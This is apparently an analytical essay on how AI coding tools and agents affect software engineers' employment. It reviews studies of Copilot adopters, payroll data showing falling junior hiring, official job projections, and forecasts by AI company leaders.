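That does not explain everything, since the studies also disagree about who benefits. The second explanation is that firms choose whether to adopt. Baird and colleagues matched adopters with similar firms, but matching accounts only for differences that researchers can observe. A bank that has privately decided to rebuild its apps next year has a reason both to buy Copilot and to recruit graduates. The researchers also checked share prices and found no sign that adopters had been on a better financial path. But a firm can plan more software without its share price moving, and many firms are not publicly traded.

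Carpanelli is also more confident because hiring rose most at firms where more staff used Copilot. But a firm expanding its engineering team would buy more licences, so selection would produce the same pattern. In the same interview with Amor, she accepts that early adopters are not a random sample and that the increase in hiring partly reflects the kind of firms they are.

The tool may also have affected firms differently. The firms in Raymond and Dillon's study are 47 years old and have about 8,300 staff on average. Smaller or younger firms may have more software that they previously could not afford to build, and may respond to cheaper code by building more of it. The LinkedIn and GitHub data also stop in 2024, which leaves less time for a slow fall in hiring to appear.

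Raymond and Dillon's evidence on causation is stronger because their firms did not choose the review dates with hiring in mind. Their estimate is imprecise, but Baird and colleagues' more precise estimate may reflect something other than Copilot's effect.

### Firms that advertise for AI specialists

A third approach is to identify adopters from their job advertisements. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, searched almost 200 million American postings for "GenAI integrators", people whose job is to bring generative AI into the firm's work. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had posted one such vacancy, which 10,433 of the 281,111 firms in their sample had done by March 2025. The study covers all occupations, so it is less specific to software than the two Copilot studies.

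Junior employment followed the same path at adopting and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It began to fall at adopters at the start of 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9 per cent lower than at other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years and continued to do so. As in Raymond and Dillon's study, firms adjusted mainly by hiring less. Junior staff at adopters became less likely to leave.

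Adopters averaged 546 staff, compared with 108 at other firms, and more than half of adopters were in information or professional services. To help account for these differences, Hosseini and Lichtinger compared junior with senior staff inside the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that affected the whole firm equally. They found the same 9 per cent gap. They also found no sign that adopters' junior employment reacted unusually strongly to unexpected changes in interest rates.

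The timing is harder to explain, because junior employment began to fall in early 2023, when few firms had advertised for an integrator, and the number of new adopters peaked that year in August. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped recruiting for work they expected AI to take over soon. The researchers cannot test this directly, but if it is right and the firms expected too much of AI, some of the lost jobs could come back. When the researchers instead lined firms up by the date of each one's first integrator vacancy, junior employment did not move unusually in the eight quarters before it. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after the vacancy and was 8 per cent lower after eight.

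The study's definition of adoption misses firms whose staff use AI without a specialist to introduce it. Those firms fall into the comparison group, which makes the measured effect smaller than the true one. The definition can also count firms that have not bought a coding tool as adopters, so the 9 per cent is not an estimate for software engineers.

### Changing the job instead of the number of jobs

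Hiring counts don't show when firms keep a job title but change the work. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, looked for such changes in 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. They used one AI model to list the tasks in each advertisement and another to judge whether generative AI could halve the time each task takes. Average exposure to generative AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, peaked at 0.415 in early 2022, fell to 0.378 and then partly recovered.

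A firm can lower its average exposure by advertising fewer exposed jobs or by changing the tasks in those jobs. Suppose a bank advertises five coding jobs with an exposure of 0.8 and five customer-facing jobs with an exposure of 0.4, for an average of 0.6. If it advertises four coding jobs and six customer-facing jobs instead, the average falls to 0.56. The bank could also keep five of each and rewrite the coding jobs to include more meetings with the fraud department, so that their exposure falls to 0.72. That also lowers the average to 0.56, but the number of coding vacancies stays the same.

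Wang and colleagues attribute 52 per cent of the fall since the third quarter of 2023 to the first kind of change, 39.5 per cent to the second, and the rest to the two happening together. For senior jobs, the mix of vacancies accounted for about 71 per cent of the fall. Junior jobs changed in both ways. In a smaller sample of postings, Hosseini and Lichtinger similarly found that tasks exposed to AI became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior staff, but not for senior staff.

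Wang and colleagues did not observe which firms used AI, so they cannot show that AI caused the changes. Exposure peaked before ChatGPT came out, and their baseline is 2021, a boom year for software vacancies, so part of the shift away from exposed jobs may just be the end of the boom. The changes in tasks within jobs are better evidence of an AI effect, since a hiring slump alone would not obviously change the tasks in the jobs that remain. These changes also fit the Copilot studies, which found that recruits had more experience and higher degrees, or more skills beyond programming.

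### Agents arrived after the data

Raymond and Dillon measured a tool that suggested code and answered questions in a chat window. Their data end in June 2025, a month after GitHub released its autonomous agent and two months before Anthropic began selling Claude Code to large firms through its business plans. The hiring estimates cover only the first year after reviews in 2023, so they stop at the end of 2024, before either agent was released.

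Even a firm that bought agents on the first day would barely show up in the data. After the Copilot reviews, hiring took about five months to start falling and almost a year to show a clear drop. If agents affected hiring at the same pace, a firm that adopted one in May 2025 would show the first signs of a decline in the autumn and a clear drop only in the spring of 2026.

The studies therefore cannot show whether agents have extended the fall in hiring to experienced engineers, or whether firms that had only reduced recruitment have started to dismiss people. They also cannot show whether agents have instead made software so much cheaper that firms take on more projects and hire more engineers. Both outcomes are possible because agents do much more than the tool in these studies. In the GitHub data, the increase in developers' pull requests was about six times as large with interactive agents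 as with autocomplete.

Carpanelli expects agents to shift demand towards senior engineers who can specify, review and integrate work, and told Amor that her own hiring result needs to be re-examined with new data. Raymond and Dillon note that their method can be reused, since software companies sell new AI products through the same regular contract reviews. The natural place to start would be the reviews of late 2025 and 2026, when firms were deciding whether to buy agents.

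## Why are new engineers losing ground while experienced ones are not?

Firms that adopted GitHub Copilot cut hiring mainly of junior engineers in code-heavy roles. Payroll records from about 25,000 American firms show a similar split between younger and older workers, in software and in other work that AI can do.

### Payroll records by age

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They follow a fixed group of these firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in total, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Payroll data are more up to date than government surveys and cover enough people to study small groups, such as young software developers. But about 30 per cent of the workers have no job title on record. The researchers worked out the missing occupations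 from the same person's earlier or later records where they could.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gave 15 per cent in July 2025. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the exposed occupations grew by about 10 per cent.

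The 19 per cent covers all exposed work, including accounting and customer service. For software developers alone, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly *Canaries Dashboard* shows that since November 2022 employment has fallen sharply at ages 22 to 25, fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups and grown among older developers. Employment of the youngest developers was down about 20 per cent when the dashboard launched in June 2026. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out all computer occupations, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs hardly changed, so an explanation that applies only to software, such as the Section 174 tax rule, cannot account for the whole pattern.

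Nela Richardson, ADP's chief economist, reported in *Canaries Dashboard* that in July 2026 employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3 per cent lower than a year earlier, the 34th month of contraction in a row. Their employment was flat in the least exposed jobs, which had been growing by 2 per cent a year since late 2022, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). Young people outside the exposed occupations are now struggling too.

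The losses extend beyond new graduates. Richardson found a 2.1 per cent fall over the year among 26- to 30-year-olds in highly exposed jobs. *'It's not going away'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article on the data to April, reports a 1.7 per cent fall among workers aged 31 to 34 and a 2 per cent rise among those aged 35 to 40. The losses seem to stop in the mid-thirties, after about ten years of work.

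### Fewer hires, steady pay

Employment can fall because firms hire fewer people or because more people leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire when a worker first appeared on a firm's payroll and a departure when a worker disappeared from it. Both have become rarer since 2022. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, so the employment gap between those jobs comes from hiring, not layoffs.

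Iscenko and Curto Millet proposed a general hiring freeze as an explanation. A freeze should especially affect occupations exposed to AI, because many require a degree and so hire most of their new staff at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept this, but they found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, which makes a freeze less likely to be the full explanation.

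Base pay has barely responded to AI. Young recruits' starting pay, after inflation, has no clear relationship with their jobs' exposure to AI. Young software developers' pay did rise somewhat faster than older developers' pay after ChatGPT came out, though the difference later narrowed. The faster rise may only reflect firms leaving their lowest-paid junior jobs unfilled. These figures exclude bonuses and company shares.

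### How reliable is the 19 per cent?

Young workers in exposed occupations began to lose ground before ChatGPT. Their employment relative to the least exposed occupations peaked in mid-2020, during the pandemic boom, at about 13 percentage points above its 2018–19 level. It was back to that level by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and has since fallen about 17 points further. The end of the boom cannot explain this further fall, but some other cause that was already at work before ChatGPT might.

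The result also depends on education. The table covers firms with records back to 2018. Each figure is the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds since November 2022 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, minus the change in the least exposed fifth.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 |
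| How often employers advertise remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| Interest rates, advertised remote work and degrees together | −8.0 |

Allowing for degrees halves the gap, and the last figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If graduates' jobs have suffered for a separate reason, such as students learning less during the pandemic, the smaller figures are closer to AI's effect. But if AI is particularly good at what universities teach, allowing for degrees removes part of that effect. The payroll data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

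The estimated fall is also smaller now in comparisons within the same firm. An earlier version of the study estimated a relative fall of 16 per cent. The August 2026 revision, which uses better occupation codes, estimates about 7 per cent for the most exposed fifth, which includes software developers, and about 11 per cent for the next fifth. Under the stricter sample rules of the original 2025 paper, the estimate for the most exposed fifth drops to about 5 per cent and is no longer distinguishable from zero.

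National surveys also show a smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. The two sources differ mostly in education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where many software engineers work, the gap was 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey, so the evidence is better for software than for the economy as a whole.

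Remote work remains a rival explanation. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online career profiles and job advertisements, found that it accounts for the fall in juniors' share of new hires in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to the ADP data but found that AI exposure explains the fall and remote work explains none of it. They do not claim that AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that no single study, including theirs, is definitive.

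### Vacancies for senior engineers

Employers also advertise mainly for experienced engineers. Indeed Hiring Lab uses software to sort job postings by seniority, based on the duties and requirements they list. Entry-level jobs typically ask for no more than a year's experience, mid-level jobs for two to four years and senior jobs for at least five. In the first quarter of 2026, 69.3 per cent of software development postings were senior, the highest share of any sector, and 4.5 per cent were entry-level. Across all sectors, about 14 per cent were senior and 46 per cent entry-level.

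The rebound in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026 seems to have left the senior share much as it was. Indeed Hiring Lab describes the rebound as concentrated in senior jobs, which accounted for 71 per cent of the growth, but that is hardly more than their existing share. If 69 per cent of postings were senior, and the total then grew by 15 per cent with 71 per cent of the new postings senior, the senior share would rise only to 69.3 per cent. The figures for growth and existing share may use different definitions, because Indeed recently changed its method.

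Most of the shift towards senior jobs happened earlier. Between 2019 and 2025, the senior share of technology postings rose by 9 percentage points, while the mid-level share fell by 7.7 points and the entry-level share by just over one. The entry-level share was so small that losing even one point is a large relative drop. Many graduates also find their first job through an internship or campus recruiting, which a count of online advertisements can miss. The fall in mid-level postings is a problem for engineers in their first job, who will need a second.

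### Graduates and students

The Associated Press report *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) put unemployment among recent computer science and computer engineering graduates at about 7.1 per cent. Graduates in philosophy, art history and ethnic studies had higher employment rates.

That comparison makes arts degrees look better than they should, because a philosophy graduate who works in a café counts as employed. The underemployment rate is the share of employed graduates whose jobs do not usually require a degree. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated it at 16.5 per cent for recent computer science graduates in 2023, less than half the rate for recent graduates in general. The figure is too old to reflect the effect of coding agents, but it suggests that most computer science graduates who found work were in jobs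 that usually require a degree.

Part of the reason is the growing number of graduates. Hollingsworth and Forster report that the number of recent graduates in the two computing subjects tripled in ten years, to about 362,000 in 2024. If employers had hired only as many as they did ten years earlier, two-thirds of these graduates would have had to look elsewhere, even without AI. International students face the added difficulty that many of the firms now recruiting are small and have never sponsored a work visa, and the US government wants to raise the fee for the main one to more than $100,000.

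Young graduates in other subjects are also having a hard time. Gaines (2026), in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, cites New York Fed data showing higher unemployment among new graduates than among all workers, and reports that economists are not sure AI is to blame. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks new research linking college subjects to jobs and earnings strengthens the case that AI is to blame, though the correction in technology hiring still plays a part.

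Students have responded quickly. By spring 2026, enrolment in computer and information science at four-year institutions had fallen by 8.4 per cent. In autumn 2026 undergraduate enrolment fell by more than 12 per cent, Business Standard reported in October, citing the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrolment data from colleges. Over two years, enrolment has fallen by 18 per cent in undergraduate programmes and 27 per cent in graduate programmes. The smaller classes will not help people looking for work now, because students who started a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will not graduate until 2030, and nobody can predict what the job market will be like then.

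### Textbook knowledge and experience

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge and complements tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people can learn from books, such as the rules of a programming language. Tacit knowledge, such as the sense that a design will cause trouble in a year, comes from practice. Much of what Naur called the theory of a program is tacit knowledge. Large language models learn mostly from text, so they acquire codified knowledge more easily. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge, while engineers with 15 years' experience have both.

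To test the idea, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had an AI model score 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on codified knowledge and on tacit knowledge. They told the model to treat programming as codified, and coaching, negotiating and solving complex problems as tacit, then averaged the scores for each occupation. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. After controlling for the share of workers with degrees, only the second result remains statistically significant. The evidence is therefore stronger that experience protects older workers than that relying on codified knowledge hurts young ones. The test covers all occupations, not just software.

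How people use AI also matters. Anthropic distinguishes conversations in which the user hands Claude a task from those in which the user works on it with Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell by about 10 per cent for each standard deviation (a common measure of spread) by which an occupation's use of Claude leaned towards handing tasks over. The effect shrank with age and was negligible among workers over 50. Working with Claude was associated with employment growth of about 2 per cent among workers aged 41 to 49. Interest rates and remote work can't easily explain this pattern, because they have no obvious connection with how people use Claude.

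### Why helping novices need not create jobs for them

In several studies, AI assistants helped beginners most. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2024), Cui, Demirer and colleagues randomly chose which of nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company would get Copilot. Output rose by 27 to 39 per cent among recent recruits and by 8 to 13 per cent among longer-serving developers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support staff by 14 per cent on average and by 34 per cent among novices and less skilled staff, while the most skilled gained almost nothing.

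Young people's employment has fallen in both software development and customer service, even though firms might be expected to hire more novices if AI narrows the gap between novices and experts. Brynjolfsson and Raymond each later co-wrote one of the studies that found these declines.

The findings can both be true because the trials measured people who already had jobs. They compared juniors who had an assistant with juniors who didn't, but a firm deciding whether to recruit also compares a junior to a coding agent. Suppose a junior engineer costs the bank $100,000 a year and finishes 40 small tasks. A senior engineer, at $100 an hour, spends three hours explaining and checking each one. Each task therefore costs $2,500 + $300 = $2,800. If an assistant makes the junior 40 per cent more productive, she finishes 56 tasks and the cost per task falls to about $2,090.

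The senior engineer could instead give the task to an agent. Suppose each attempt costs $100 in computing and the same three hours of her time, worth $300, and half the attempts fail. A finished task costs 2 × $400 = $800. Even if only one attempt in five succeeded, the agent would cost $2,000 per finished task, still slightly less than the junior. The assistant made the junior much more productive, but the bank now has less reason to hire her.

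The same calculation helps explain why experienced engineers have kept their jobs. With the agent, the bank needs six hours of the senior engineer's time for each finished task instead of three. That time will fall if agents become more reliable.

### Who pays for the training?

Junior engineers learn how a system works by fixing its minor faults, and the value of those fixes helps pay for their training. If agents do the fixes, the firm has to pay for the training separately.

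Suppose a bank pays a junior engineer $100,000 a year for three years, and her work is worth $60,000 in the first year, $100,000 in the second and $150,000 in the third. The bank loses money on her at first but ends up $10,000 ahead. If agents take over $30,000 worth of her work in each of the first two years, the bank ends up $50,000 behind, even though she is just as good an engineer in her third year as she would have been without them.

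Juniors could pay for their own training by accepting lower salaries. At $80,000 a year, the bank would again gain $10,000. But starting pay has not fallen in exposed jobs, perhaps because employers are slow to cut it. A low starting salary is also risky for both sides. The bank may lose the engineer to a competitor as soon as she becomes profitable, and she may accept low pay for training she never gets. Each firm would rather recruit engineers whom another firm has trained, and if they all do this, nobody trains new ones.

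AI may reduce the effort of training junior engineers as well as the rewards. A junior who can ask an agent about the card system takes up less of her colleagues' time, though she can't learn from the agent what nobody wrote down.

### Will firms run out of experienced engineers?

A shortage of senior engineers would take a long time to appear. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 engineers with 40-year careers, with 25 people joining and 25 retiring each year. If the number of recruits halves, the number of engineers with at least five years' experience stays at 875 for the first five years. It is about 7 per cent lower after ten years and about 21 per cent lower after 20 years.

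In the same example, the number of mid-level engineers, those with two to five years' experience, falls much sooner, halving within five years. Tracy Camp, who runs the Computing Research Association, which represents university computing departments and research laboratories, told Hollingsworth and Forster that if firms do not change how they hire, "they're not going to have mid-level career people in a few years". Her association has urged industry leaders to invest in entry-level staff.

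A shortage of experienced engineers would help those already established, because firms would have to compete for them. It would not protect the occupation, which would have fewer members and be harder to enter. Firms would also have more reason to recruit experienced engineers abroad or to automate senior work. If they need fewer senior engineers by the time the shortage arrives, they may never notice it.

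### What universities and employers have done

Employers are asking universities to take on more of the training. Nicholas Mattei, who teaches computer science at Tulane University, told Hollingsworth and Forster that companies want graduates who can start in something like a middle-management role instead of as junior developers, which he called "kind of crazy".

Some universities are trying to meet the demand. Staff at Georgia Tech found out what the telecommunications company AT&T wanted from its interns, then trained students for a month before their internships began. The university plans to expand the program under the name "Bootcamp to Industry". Its recruiters are also inviting a wider range of employers to job fairs, and a forestry company called to ask for help with AI.

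Employers like these may offer graduates another way in. Jack Zemke, a Tulane student, sent out hundreds of applications with little response before a civil engineering firm hired him to introduce its staff to AI. A year later he moved to an AI start-up. His story fits the argument that cheaper software will create work at firms that never employed software engineers, but a small firm with no senior software engineers cannot teach a graduate much about the job. Universities can teach more codified knowledge, and a month of preparation can help a student do well in an internship. But learning why a bank's systems work as they do takes years of working there, and the bank has to be willing to pay for those years.

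## What if AI learns to do the rest of the job?

An engineer who has spent years at a bank knows undocumented details of its systems, but this protects her only while AI lacks that knowledge. The strongest argument that AI will replace engineers applies the same reasoning to the whole job. Engineers have kept their work because AI is worse at settling requirements, checking code and releasing software to customers than at writing code, but it is improving at all of these. In October 2026 GitHub reported that agents were involved in one in three pull requests, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier, according to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026).

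### The value of the last human task

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. His model multiplies the quality of every step to get the quality of the product, so one bad step can ruin the whole product. *O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, applies this to jobs. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among her tasks, so when a machine takes over one of them, she has more time for the others and does them better.

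Suppose an engineer's job has four tasks: specifying, coding, testing and releasing. The quality of each task is proportional to the hours she spends on it, with ten hours giving a quality of 1. Her output is the product of the four qualities, so if she splits a 40-hour week equally, it is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If AI takes over two tasks at a quality of 1, she can spend 20 hours on each of the others, and output rises to 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. The table shows what happens as AI gets better at all four tasks and the firm always chooses the best division of work.

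| Quality of AI's work | Best output with the engineer | Output of AI alone | What the engineer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 108 | 81 | 27 |
| 3.5 | 172 | 150 | 21 |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 0 |

From the third row on, AI does three tasks and the engineer spends her whole week on the last one, reaching a quality of 4. The better AI does the other three, the more her one task is worth. Her contribution peaks when AI's quality is 3, then falls to zero when AI matches her at 4. A reader who commented on Imas's article about the model warned white-collar workers that "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". In a job with 20 tasks, the fall would be even more sudden, because the peak would come when AI reached 95 per cent of her best quality.

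The numbers are based on the assumption that AI is equally good at every task, which is untrue of software. But the pattern predates the current debate. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, found that automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work on the others, while automating the whole task lowers it.

The model makes today's evidence hard to interpret. Senior engineers' steady employment fits the argument that AI complements them, but the substitution argument also predicts steady employment until AI can do the last task.

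Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that if AI automated 90 per cent of a job, everyone would do the remaining 10 per cent. Gans illustrates the idea in *The Last Ten Per Cent* with a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and can spend more time on the client's aims and strategy. Engineers as a group would keep the same amount of work only if customers bought ten times as many projects, since each would take a tenth of the hours.

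### What sets pay after that

Once AI can do the last task as well as a person, the cost of the AI limits what a firm will pay the person. If an agent could do a year of an engineer's remaining work for $30,000 of computing, a firm would have no reason to pay her more than that for the same work. If the price of computing then halved, the limit would fall to $15,000.

Pascual Restrepo, who wrote *Automation and New Tasks* with Acemoglu, has modelled an economy in which AI can eventually do every task that growth depends on. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), wages in his model converge to the value of the computing power needed to replicate a worker's skill. That value may not be low at first, since heavy use of AI can already cost more than an engineer's salary.

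New tasks may protect workers less than they did after earlier inventions. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), people do a new task first because AI has no data on it, and their work produces the data that later lets AI take it over. An engineer who corrects an agent's design, for example, may be producing data that helps AI replace her. If the new task resembles older ones, AI may be able to do it soon after it appears, without people doing it first. The paper is theoretical, and it is unclear how much data an unusual banking system would yield.

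### Being better than AI may not be enough

An engineer can lose a task to AI even if she still does it better. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps and lets AI carry out several adjacent ones as a "chain", with no person in between. Suppose the bank's agent writes the code for freezing a card, then the error messages, then the tests. The engineer might write clearer messages, but the better wording may not justify stopping the agent, explaining the work to her and handing it back.

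In a chain of tasks, a small improvement in AI can also have a large effect. If a job has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it completes the job without an error in 35 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it does so in 90 per cent of attempts. Engineers who had been checking every step might then need to check only the result.

Firms can also regroup tasks into different jobs. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that this can protect a senior job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. For example, a firm keeps the senior engineer who meets the client, designs the system and directs the agents, but cuts the junior who used to write the code. This matches the pattern in the payroll records, but regrouping protects the senior engineer only until AI can do the tasks that hold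 her job together.

### Why economists and AI executives disagree

Leaders of AI companies expect AI to transform the economy within decades or even years, while many economists expect modest gains. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of this disagreement to weak links. He cites an estimate that AI will raise output by 4 per cent by 2040, with explosive growth perhaps detectable some time after 2100.

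In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation raises productivity by shifting tasks to machines, which improve quickly, but the tasks left to people limit overall growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. He expects large gains only once AI has taken over the vast majority of such weak links.

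Slow growth in the whole economy would not necessarily protect software engineers, because the weak links may be outside software. A bank's agents could build any feature it wants, but the bank might still wait months for its regulator's approval. Jones warns about the damage a criminal could do with an AI that was superhuman at software engineering, so he evidently thinks software could be automated well before the rest of the economy.

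*Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that human checking will be the last bottleneck, limiting growth even if AI does 99 per cent of the execution. Restrepo's model differs mainly in assuming that AI eventually does the checking too. Which is right about software depends on whether AI can check its own work well enough for a bank to rely on it, and on who has to pay when it fails.

### What the official projections assume

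BLS publishes new ten-year projections every year. In August 2026, it projected that the number of software developers would grow by 10 per cent, from 1,717,800 in 2025 to 1,892,600 in 2035, while total employment would grow by 3.5 per cent. WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook*, which republishes BLS data, gives a fall of 7.3 per cent for programmers. Its figures for developers and testers match those in the BLS handbook.

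The table compares this round with the three before it.

| Decade | Developers at the start | Developers at the end | Change in developers (%) | Change in programmers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–32 | 1,594,500 | 2,004,900 | +25.7 | −11.2 |
| 2023–33 | 1,692,100 | 1,995,700 | +17.9 | −9.6 |
| 2024–34 | about 1,694,000 | about 1,962,000 | +15.8 | −6 |
| 2025–35 | 1,717,800 | 1,892,600 | +10.2 | −7.3 |

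BLS previously expected two million developers by 2032 but now expects fewer than 1.9 million by 2035. The projected gain has fallen from about 410,000 jobs to 175,000. Even that smaller gain would require growth to pick up a little, from an average of 12,900 jobs a year between 2023 and 2025 to about 17,500.

Job projections can be far off. In 2022, there were 147,400 programmers, and BLS expected the number to fall to 130,800 by 2032. By 2024 it had already fallen to 121,200, though some of the decline may only reflect changes in job titles.

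BLS (2025) explained that developers could use AI to write, test and document code, but that firms might also need more developers to build and maintain AI systems. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* reports that the agency's research covered AI agents and that it expected computer occupations to be among those that change the most. BLS adjusts its figures for new technology conservatively, only when it has convincing evidence.

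The projections also assume that productivity and technology will advance about as they have in the past. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) warns that if technology advances much faster, its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results". If BLS assumed the same increase in productivity growth for every industry, its projections would show more output but the same number of jobs, because it also assumes full employment. To project job losses in software, it would need to know how much faster productivity will rise there than elsewhere, and it has no data on that.

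Software output has been growing by about 9.3 per cent a year, according to Bessen's figures. If that continues, the number of developers would rise by 10 per cent over the decade if output per developer grew by about 8 per cent a year. If AI raised growth in output per developer to 12 per cent a year and sales did not speed up, the number of developers would instead fall by about 22 per cent. Cheaper software would probably speed up sales and make the fall smaller.

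### Predictions by AI company leaders

Leaders of AI companies have made bolder forecasts, and the dates given in some of them have now arrived. These leaders have a commercial reason to exaggerate what AI will do, but they also see new models before anyone else.

| Made | By | Prediction | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, on Joe Rogan's podcast | Meta and other companies would probably have an AI able to work as a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Missed |
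| March 2025 | Amodei, at the Council on Foreign Relations | AI would write 90% of code, and then essentially all of it | September 2025, then March 2026 | Missed for software in general, closer at AI companies |
| May 2025 | Amodei, to the news site Axios | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | Between 2026 and 2030 | Open |
| October 2025 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, in a broadcast | OpenAI would have an automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |
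| October 2025 | Altman, in the same broadcast | OpenAI would have an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Open |
| January 2026 | Amodei, at the World Economic Forum in Davos | AI might do most or all of what software engineers do | Between July 2026 and January 2027 | Unlikely to be met |

GitHub's figures are the best check on Amodei's first prediction, that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code by September 2025. That month, agents were involved in fewer than one in ten pull requests. Autocomplete wrote some of the remaining code, but far too little to bring the total to 90 per cent. At the leading AI companies, though, AI now writes most of the code.

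In the same answer in March 2025, Amodei said that engineers would become more productive as long as AI did small parts of the work badly, and that AI would eventually take over those parts too. This is the argument about the last human task, but he gave no date for it, as he did for his Davos prediction. In October 2026, however, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks, and American companies were still hiring engineers that spring.

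OpenAI announced in September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that it had its automated intern and was still aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This matters to software engineers because much AI research consists of writing, running and debugging programs. A system that could carry out a research project alone would choose the problem and judge the result as well as write the code. Between March and October 2026, the failure rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks fell from 77 to 54 per cent. If it kept falling at the same proportional rate, it would still be about 23 per cent in March 2028, so OpenAI would need faster progress to hand over whole projects. Progress may well speed up, since the company's agents now help with the research.

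### Tasks that nobody can mark

The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan addressed this question in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan also wrote the essay that compares software development to a sandwich. All three expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks, where someone can check the answer, and on open-ended ones. They also argue that the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities.

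Software work includes both verifiable and open-ended problems. The Bun rewrite was verifiable because a million checks showed whether each change worked. Whether a bank should let customers block a card at only one shop is an open-ended question, and the bank will not know if its answer was right until people have used the feature for months. AI companies can train a model on verifiable problems by rewarding it for passing the tests, but they have no quick score to reward on open-ended ones.

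Two tests of AI's judgement in AI research point in opposite directions. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research plans. The best model agreed with the experts' choices 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and people scored an estimated 77. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it. With only 92 pairs, differences of a few points mean little, but the rerun gives no sign that newer models have better judgement.

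*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on eight open-ended research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used its experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts, and that efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

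Feedback may explain the difference. In *TasteVal*, the model could learn from the result of each experiment before choosing the next, whereas in *TASTE* it had to judge a plan before anyone had tried it. If feedback is the reason, AI will do better on product decisions that a firm can test quickly. A bank could have an agent try two versions of a card-freeze screen on a few thousand customers and keep the one that works better. The bank cannot quickly test whether to replace its card-processing system, and such decisions are rarer and usually made by a few senior people.

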